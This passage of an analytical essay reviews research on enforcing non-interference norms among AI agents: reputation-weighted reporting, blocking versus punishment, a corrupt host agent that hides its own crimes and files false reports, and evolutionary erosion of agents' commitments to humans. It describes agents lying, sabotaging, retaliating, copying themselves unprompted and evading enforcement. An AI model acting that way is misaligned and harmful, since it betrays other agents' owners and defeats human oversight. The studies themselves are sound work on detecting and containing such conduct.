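The escalating penalty also punishes honest mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if any fixed share of an agent's reports is false, its reputation under EscRepVote eventually falls toward zero. They present this as protection against liars, but the reputation of an honest agent that is wrong one time in twenty would also drop below 2/3 after about 120 reports. This hardly matters in a run of 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would have to let old errors expire. It would also have to limit each owner to one identity, because a liar could otherwise return under a new name with a reputation of 2/3.

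### No mechanism won everywhere

The table shows results for the fine-tuned agents and those explicitly instructed to abuse reports. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than random removal at removing violators and sparing compliant agents. Higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Advertising, fine-tuned | Advertising, told to abuse | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, told to abuse |
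|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and a close third in the other. Backfire came first most often, in five combinations, because agents that constantly lied got themselves removed, but it did worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots. An operator that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face therefore has good reason to choose EscRepVote.

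I wouldn't read much into small differences between the scores. In a separate test with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against the fine-tuned advertisers, compared with 2.76 in the table. That difference is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote.

Real platforms probably also have fewer violators. Suppose a mechanism removes 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant agents. If half of 100 agents are violators, it removes 45 violators and two or three compliant agents. If only two are violators, it removes about two violators and five compliant agents, so most of its removals are mistakes.

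EscRepVote also never removes an agent for filing false reports; it only ignores the agent's reports from then on. Under a non-interference norm, a false report that gets a rival removed is itself a violation, so the norm would need a separate penalty for such reports.

### Violations that nobody reports

Agents that refuse to break a rule may still not report others that do. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a model at successive stages of training by casting agents as engineers and asking them to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99 percent refused at every stage. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68 percent to 36–38 percent before returning to 68 percent later in training.

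Fear can also keep victims quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model an offender that threatens to retaliate if the authorities step in. If the operator inspects the freight agent only when the drug company's agent complains, the freight agent can infer from any inspection that the drug company's agent complained. Random inspections would make that inference less certain. The freight agent would then have to retaliate even against victims that had said nothing, which would make its threat harder to maintain and silence less safe.

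Harsher penalties can make victims even less likely to report violations, according to Pei and Strulovici's *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019). An offender that faces a severe penalty has a reason not to create several victims at once, so each victim will doubt that anyone else has a complaint. If a lone report is unlikely to succeed and may bring retaliation, the victim does better to say nothing. In their model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence and violations can become common. One remedy is a milder penalty. The later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), adds that in the opposite case, where the existence of one victim makes others more likely, the risk of retaliation makes reports more informative.

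These models suggest that if an operator detects few violations, raising the penalty to compensate could backfire where reports are the only evidence. That risk should matter much less where a log can prove the act, because then a single report is enough.

### Blocking an act or punishing it afterward

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared these two approaches in a rebuilt version of Emergence World, the simulated town where agents could burn down buildings, steal and punch. They ran the town 79 times, for two or three simulated days each, and fixed their hypotheses and methods in writing before the main runs of each study. They ran all ten agents on a Grok model, which they chose as the hardest case. Two of the three researchers designed CoordX, the protocol they were testing, and all three designed its system of rules. They have published every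 run, their code and their data.

CoordX stores each action as a signed entry in a record, and its rules determine which entries are valid. Signing the entries without enforcing any rules made no clear difference to crime. When the rules blocked all four crime tools, the agents committed no crimes in any run. This result was guaranteed, because blocked actions never reached the town.

In one run that allowed a limited amount of intimidation, the agents used up the allowance and switched to punching, so a block has to cover every harmful act. In another run, where the rules blocked every crime, seven of the ten agents still died for lack of energy. Blocking also restricts honest agents, but nobody measured by how much. The four blocked tools, out of 39, had no legitimate use in the town, but in a processor pool an agent sometimes has good reason to kill another agent's job, such as when it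 has frozen and its owner asks for help. A rule against killing jobs would have to make an exception when the owner has signed a permission.

Punishment worked much less well. In a study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few went there. Runs without sanctions had 191 crimes, while runs with sanctions had 267 when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when it came from the signed record. When the researchers then let agents report from anywhere, victims and witnesses reported about a third of all crimes.

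| Source of proof | Crimes | Reports | Reports proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 154 | 50 | 42% |
| Signed record | 118 | 39 | 92% |

One agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict". When another crime followed a sanction, it came within about an hour of simulated time in half of cases. Agents took one turn an hour, so Anchor often reoffended at its next opportunity.

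Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agent that received them. One possible reason, by their own rough calculation, is that the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence, and a proven report took 210 from the offender. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was only about 69 points even if every report was proven. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38 percent of crimes, or 78 percent if they had to rely on witnesses. The study therefore doesn't show that a larger expected penalty would have failed. It might well have failed with Anchor, though, because a penalty deters an agent only if it takes away something the agent's goal requires, and Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

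The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof came from witnesses and 11 when it came from the record. The certainty of proof may have deterred them, but so may the statement in their instructions that a reported crime "is always proven".

Offenders also committed crimes against the agents that reported them, 61 in the police-station study and 32 in the next. Some of these attacks may not have been revenge, because Anchor attacked others so often anyway. Still, punishment depends on victims' reports and leaves those victims open to retaliation, while blocking an act requires no report.

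### When the enforcer cheats

In all of these runs, an honest program checked every action and judged every report. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organizations and had the one that owned Anchor run the platform. While this host was honest, no agent committed a crime. They then programmed the host to let its own agents' crimes through, delete them from the log and file a false report against a rival every four hours.

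Over five runs, the cheating host let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor. All 42 complaints against the host's agents failed. Its 55 false reports all succeeded, and each led to a penalty for an innocent agent.

With a shared record, an action took effect only if every other organization's computers approved it. A report succeeded only if every organization except the accused's confirmed the offense. Under these rules, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected this result because it follows from the design, and they treated it as a check that the experiment was working.

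Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the victims to stop complaining or strike back, but they did neither. The host's rivals filed 24 complaints on the second day, up from three on the first, although no complaint had ever succeeded. No agent proposed expelling any of the cheating organization's agents. At least in these short runs, the agents did nothing effective about a corrupt enforcer.

The shared record has a weakness that the study didn't test. If everyone else must approve an action, each organization can veto the others' actions. In the study, the cheating organization applied the rules honestly to its rivals, but in a real pool the freight company's computer could refuse the drug company's valid requests. The record would show that the refusal was improper, but the screening would still have stopped. Requiring approval from only one other organization would remove the veto, but any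 two organizations could then approve each other's attacks on the third.

Two colluding organizations could also confirm a false report against the third if their word were enough. Requiring an entry signed by the accused agent would make this harder, because they couldn't forge the signature.

The study also kept one trusted component, the program that ran the town and carried out only approved actions. In a processor pool, though, whoever controls the machines can switch off a job without approval. A shared record could show that nobody had authorized the shutdown, but couldn't prevent it.

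### What a log can settle

The idea of proving misconduct from signed records is much older than language-model agents. In Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel's *PeerReview* (2007), each computer in a network keeps a message log that it can't secretly alter. Any other computer can ask for the log and replay it on a reference copy of the software. If the results differ, the log is proof of a fault. A computer that followed the rules can use its own log to clear itself.

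Replaying works only if software always does the same thing with the same inputs, and language models often don't. But a processor pool can check whether an agent held a reservation or a permission when it killed a job, without replaying the agent's reasoning. If everything is checked, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers. Haeberlen and colleagues found that this limits complete detection to networks of a few hundred computers, but that checking larger networks is practical if a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable.

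If an agent doesn't release its processors, even a perfect log can't show whether its message is late or was never sent. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore allow others only to suspect the agent and stop dealing with it until it responds. A log also can't show whether a statement about the outside world is true. In their example, a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale.

| Act | Can the pool block it? | What can a log prove? | What needs judgment? |
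|---|---|---|---|
| Killing another agent's job | Yes, unless the owner has signed a permission | Who did it, and without permission | Whether an emergency excused it |
| Flooding the queue | Yes, with a limit on requests | How many requests each agent sent | Whether the limit is fair |
| Keeping processors too long | Yes, if reservations expire automatically | That no release arrived | Whether the delay was deliberate |
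| Threatening sabotage | Only the sabotage | Who sent the message | Whether it was a threat |
| Lying about faulty processors | No | Who made the claim | Whether the sender knew it was false |
| Filing a false report | Not without blocking true ones too | Often, that the accused did nothing | Whether the reporter lied or made a mistake |
| Buying up capacity over several months | Only above a fixed cap | Every purchase | How much is too much |

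Experiments suggest that agents cope better with false accusations when they can check them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models tested, the other agents compared the public reports and discounted the false ones.

Ng and Shen had saboteurs attack their mediated market with subtler accusations. The most effective saboteurs cited real trades from the public ledger and then invented a motive, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could confirm the trades but could not check the motive. The saboteurs also flooded honest agents with attractive offers they didn't intend to honor. In the first 50 rounds after they arrived, trade between honest agents was 28.5 percent lower than with programs that simply cheated. Over the whole run,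 honest agents' total utility was 13.3 percent lower. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each version of the attack had only one run and a much cruder version raised utility by 14 percent.

Sometimes a more precise rule can replace judgment. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a storage network whose members choose how much space to contribute. A member that contributes nothing breaks no rule, so a log can't reveal a violation unless the rules set a minimum. The pool could similarly cap how much capacity one owner may hold, which would make slow exclusion a checkable violation. Somebody would still have to choose the cap, and owners could evade it by buying through accounts that appear unrelated.

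A rule against deception is harder to make precise, so the pool would need a judge, preferably one that doesn't compete with the agents it judges. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions or slower service instead of permanent removal when the evidence is ambiguous. These lighter penalties do less harm to an innocent agent but require a more accurate judge. If the penalty is capped at 3, the amount a victim of interference loses, restraint is the better choice only when the judge convicts violators at least 67 percentage points more often than innocent agents.

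## Whether the norm survives when agents are copied, revised and replaced

Suppose the freight company runs twenty agents in the pool, each with slightly different instructions. Every month it deletes the five that delivered least and replaces them with copies of the five that delivered most. If agents that sometimes kill a rival's job deliver more, the company will have more of them each month, even though no agent decided to abandon the norm and nobody at the company asked for sabotage.

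Selection of this kind requires only that agents differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that some agents get copied more than others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created these conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with twenty agents that ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their instructions. The agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. In one market, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded version of a highly profitable agent's.

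At first the agents wrote an average of 309 tokens per question, enough to bankrupt an agent in its fifth round. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 percent to 10 percent. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them, so they can't have planned this. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so a market that charged only for length also selected against accuracy. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from one original agent. Rewording alone doesn't explain the result, because accuracy didn't fall when Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random.

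Restraint could disappear from a processor pool in the same way. An agent that checks who a job belongs to before killing it takes longer than one that doesn't, so an owner that selects only for speed may also select against restraint.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition would have this effect on AI systems generally. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of an agent told "never break the law" and a few more, so it will tend to do better. Companies under pressure from rivals will then copy it. Hendrycks concluded that the most influential AI agents would probably be selfish, even if some developers succeeded in building altruistic ones.

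Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that intelligent planning may prevent selection from favoring selfish traits. They agree that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think that even supervised breeding could go wrong, because breeders can only test how a complex system behaves and may miss rare failures. They also point out that some AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep central control over how AI systems reproduce.

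But human control over copying may do little to sustain a non-interference norm. The freight company already decides which of its agents to copy, and it profits when they take the drug company's processors. It would have a reason to stop copying agents that break the norm only if it had to pay for the violations.

Changes to agents can also be deliberate. Harris (2026) considers AI systems that design their own descendants in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. An agent like this could build the norm into its successors if it valued the norm, or leave it out if it found the norm inconvenient.

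Hendrycks's comparison of the two agents also leaves out how other agents respond to them. If other agents can see which rule each one follows, they may stop trading with the one whose rule is weaker.

### A farming economy

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, considered a future in which AI agents do all the productive work and hold the principle that they should give part of what they produce to humans. Chassang studied whether agents could preserve this principle by refusing to trade with those that had dropped it.

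Half of the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms. Each round has three stages:

1. Each farm plants a crop.
2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm. If both agree to trade, they make beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each farm gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

Some farms then die, and the survivors acquire the replacement farms in proportion to how much each had invested. A new farm inherits its owner's *constitution*, a short list of written principles. Farms can read each other's constitutions before they trade, much as the programs in an open-source game can read each other's code.

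Each of Chassang's farms follows its constitution, so unlike the agents in the repeated games, the farms don't respond to the prospect of punishment. Refusing to trade with farms that have bad principles works because it leaves them nothing to invest, so their principles spread more slowly or die out.

The mathematical version of the model uses *replicator dynamics*, in which each type of agent grows or shrinks according to how well it does compared with the average. If every crop has a yield of 1, a type's fitness is

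f = (1 − s) × t

where s is the share of its beer that it gives to humans and t is the proportion of the population with which it can trade. The type's share of the population grows at the rate

f / (average fitness) − 1

Suppose 99 percent of farms are altruists that give away half their beer, 1 percent are selfish farms that give nothing, and every farm trades with every other. The altruists have a fitness of 0.5 and the selfish farms a fitness of 1, so the average fitness is 0.505. The selfish farms' share initially grows by about 98 percent per generation, while the altruists' share shrinks by about 1 percent.

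### Why chains of enforcement unravel

If the altruists refuse to trade with farms that don't share, a few selfish farms can no longer spread. But second-order free-riders, which share but trade with anyone, still can. The altruists could add a rule against trading with these free-riders, another against trading with farms that lack that rule, and so on.

Chassang's first proposition is that no finite chain of this kind can make a population that gives to humans evolutionarily stable. No farm checks whether its partners follow the highest rule in the chain. A farm that drops that rule keeps all its old trading partners and may gain new ones, so nothing drives it out. Once enough farms have dropped the highest rule, farms can safely drop the one below it. Eventually no farm loses anything by keeping all its beer. A population of selfish farms is stable, because a lone altruist grows more slowly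 than the others and a lone enforcer has nobody to trade with.

The second proposition concerns a rule that refers to itself: trade only with farms that are at least as demanding as you are, including about this rule. Dropping any part of the constitution now violates it, so there is no unprotected top rule. If a share e of the farms are invaders, a norm enforcer's fitness is (1 − s) × (1 − e), because it can trade only with other enforcers. An invader can trade only with other invaders, so its fitness is at most e. The enforcers are sure to recover if

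e < (1 − s) / (2 − s)

When they give away half their beer, they can recover from any invasion by less than a third of the population.

### Why even the recursive rule can fail

A third of the population is a high threshold for a single invasion. But in a finite population where constitutions keep changing, chance will eventually produce a large enough group of invaders. The usual test is *stochastic stability*, which identifies the states a population will occupy in the long run when mutations are rare but never stop.

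Chassang's third proposition applies this test to N farms, each either a norm enforcer or selfish. One farm at a time dies and gets a replacement. Mutations are so rare that one type usually takes over before the next mutation occurs, so the result depends on how often a single mutant's descendants take over:

- A selfish mutant takes over from enforcers with probability 1 / (2 − s)^(N − 1).
- An enforcer mutant takes over from selfish farms with probability ((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N − 1).

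If mutations in both directions are equally common, the long-run share of enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N − 1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1))

With ten farms and half the beer given away, a selfish mutant takes over about once in every 38 times it appears, and an enforcer mutant once in 19,683. The long-run share of enforcers is therefore 1/513, or about 0.2 percent. If only a tenth of the beer were given away, their share would be 28 percent with ten farms but 0.003 percent with a hundred.

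Enforcers are more vulnerable than selfish farms because sharing slows their growth. They grow faster than selfish farms only when they make up more than two thirds of the population, and below that share the selfish farms grow faster. The assumption about mutations favors the enforcers because, as Chassang points out, there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it after losing it.

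### Enforcing only from a position of strength

The fourth proposition describes *pragmatic* norm enforcers, whose behavior depends on how common they are. While they are a minority, they trade with everybody and give humans nothing, just as selfish farms do. Once they reach a threshold of at least half the population, they trade only with each other. They start giving to humans at a second threshold, which must be at least two thirds of the population if they eventually give away half their beer.

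Pragmatic enforcers never grow more slowly than selfish farms, so selection never works against them. Chassang proved that, when mutations are very rare, pragmatic enforcers make up the entire population at least half of the time. In one set of calculations, Chassang had them exclude others once they reached 50 percent of the population, begin sharing at 85 percent and share fully at 95 percent. By the formulas in the proof, a population of ten farms would consist entirely of pragmatic enforcers with these thresholds about 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for unconditional enforcers.

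The drawback is that humans get nothing from pragmatic enforcers until almost everyone is one. Under a non-interference norm, the equivalent agent would interfere freely until most others followed the norm, so it would never be the first to show restraint. However, it would fit Bicchieri's definition of a norm follower much better than an unconditional altruist does, because its compliance depends on what others do.

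### Language models on the farms

Chassang also ran the economy with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making all the decisions. Each starting constitution was tested in ten runs, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds. Each farm had to learn which seeds grew best, and it could remember this only by writing it into its constitution, which had room for ten principles. After each round, the model revised every constitution. One randomly chosen principle also had a 25 percent chance of being rewritten from scratch based on the farm's latest results. Forty farms died each round, and new ones replaced them.

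All the constitutions began by requiring farms to give humans at least half of their beer, though the pragmatic version allowed 30 percent when the trading partner had no commitment to share. Enforcers also refused to trade with partners that weren't committed to giving humans at least 40 percent, and norm enforcers added the recursive rule. Pragmatic norm enforcers relaxed their trading rules if humans had received less than 40 percent of all beer in the previous round.

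| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

The recursive rule did little for humans. They got a larger share than from simple enforcers, but the total was smaller because farms turned down so many productive trades. The pragmatic farms completed about as many trades as the norm enforcers and gave humans about a quarter more beer.

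Giving declined under every constitution, though the pragmatic one did better throughout. By the last twenty rounds, humans were getting only about 6 percent of the beer under the first three. On most farms, commitments gradually weakened, acquired conditions or were replaced by notes about seeds. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, when there was little generosity left to protect, which suggests that enforcement can outlast the principle it was meant to enforce.

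Selection may not have caused all of this decline. The model saw each farm's recent results and revised its constitution in every round, so it might have weakened the principles even if every farm had been equally likely to survive. Pilgrim and colleagues could rule out this kind of explanation in their market because they also removed agents at random, but Chassang reports no such comparison. Chassang also used high rates of death and rewriting to save money by speeding up evolution, so the hundred rounds are weak evidence of how many months a principle would last in a real pool.

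The constitutions ranked in the same order with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in ten runs each. With gpt-5-mini, Chassang ran each constitution once under each of two revision procedures. The pragmatic farms gave the largest share under both procedures, about 40 percent, but under one of them the norm enforcers gave less than the simple enforcers.

Other experiments suggest that revision can weaken a norm even when no agents die. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that language-model agents that adapt their strategies to experience quickly lose much of their initial alignment, and that deviant behavior can spread between agents by imitation. Chassang sees something similar in the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents spread ideas through a shared message board. One agent passed its research to a newcomer in writing, along with a mistaken belief about how their task would be scored.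 Deleting the first agent would not have removed this text. The newcomer accepted the belief and went on to organize hundreds of other agents.

### When restraint benefits the group

Beer given to humans is a loss to the farms as a whole, so a population of generous farms grows more slowly than a population of selfish ones. Non-interference can instead help a population grow faster. Chassang draws a similar contrast with human societies, where punishing defectors can spread because it helps the group cooperate and outgrow its rivals.

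The formula for the long-run share of enforcers shows how much this could matter. The term 1 − s is the amount that two enforcers can invest after trading, relative to two selfish farms. In the interference game, mutual restraint pays three times as much as mutual interference, so the corresponding ratio is 3 instead of 1/2. If agents could recognize each other's rules and have nothing to do with agents of the other type, the long-run share of enforcers among ten agents would be

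3⁹ / (1 + 3⁹)

or 99.995 percent, instead of 0.2 percent.

But agents often can't avoid those that break the norm. A farm can deny its partner beer by refusing to trade, but the freight agent can kill the drug company's job without the company's consent. Refusing to trade also has no effect on an agent that needs no partners. Chassang accepts that a population can't discipline itself once production is concentrated among a few of its members.

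The victims could interfere in return, which would leave both sides with 1. This retaliation would still favor the norm if they could recognize violators before suffering any loss. But the recursive rule would be much harder to justify, because it would also require agents to attack those that had harmed nobody and had only been lenient toward violators. Under a norm against interference, such attacks would themselves look like violations.

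When agents can't recognize or exclude violators, even restraint that benefits the group can disappear. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who had AI assistants play three games in which selfish choices hurt the group. Language models wrote the assistants' strategies, after being instructed either to be selfish or to serve the group. The players were anonymous, and users tended to copy the model and instructions of others who earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended strongly on how many assistants played together.

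| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with group-serving instructions | 18–56% | 9–19% |
| Welfare, from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible) | 57–91% | 4–23% |

When groups are small, some consist by chance entirely of cooperative assistants, which earn more than most others and attract imitators. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish assistants, which share the benefits of everyone else's restraint. A norm among agents therefore seems more likely to last if each agent deals mostly with a few others, as in the theory of repeated games.

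Restraint does better under selection when the same two agents keep meeting. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four recent models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the interference game. The strategies then competed in populations of twelve, where successful types were more likely to be copied, until one type had taken over. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style, with 500 runs per combination. Neutral strategies, which also cooperated readily with nonaggressive opponents, won most often in the other two.

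Errors removed much of this advantage. Aggressive strategies took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs when agents always did what they intended, but in 14 to 40 percent when each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. When errors were possible and eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs. Chance alone would produce about the same result from that start, so selection did little to restore cooperation.

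Whether agents compete to survive or only to reproduce may also matter. In a simulation described in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of language-model agents' actions under moderate survival pressure, which removes agents that fail. Attacks disappeared when all agents survived but not all reproduced. An owner that kept its less successful agents running might therefore see less interference than one that deleted them, though this comparison comes from a single simulated world.

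### Small violations and weak penalties

Chassang's enforcers all depend on reading other agents' principles. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how damaging even a slight lack of transparency could be. In their model, machines make both consumer goods and new machines, and their software determines how much of each. If buyers can see exactly how a machine's software works, machines that make too many new machines sell for low prices and die out. But if buyers get only an imperfect signal, the only stable outcome is one where machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

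This happens because, as a deviation gets smaller, the market's penalty for it shrinks faster than its advantage. For a very small deviation, the advantage is much larger than the penalty, so the market can't keep out machines that are only slightly worse for people. A non-interference norm could erode in the same way if agents took slightly more than their share and others had to judge their intentions from noisy evidence. An exact quota and a reliable log would help, because others could then detect even a small excess.

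Weak penalties may also favor more skillful violators. Chassang compares them to antibiotic doses too low to kill bacteria, which select for resistant strains. If the pool suspends only agents that kill jobs clumsily, owners will copy the agents that kill jobs unnoticed. Chassang recommends containing detected violators quickly, then finding the files they created or used and blocking other agents' access to them.
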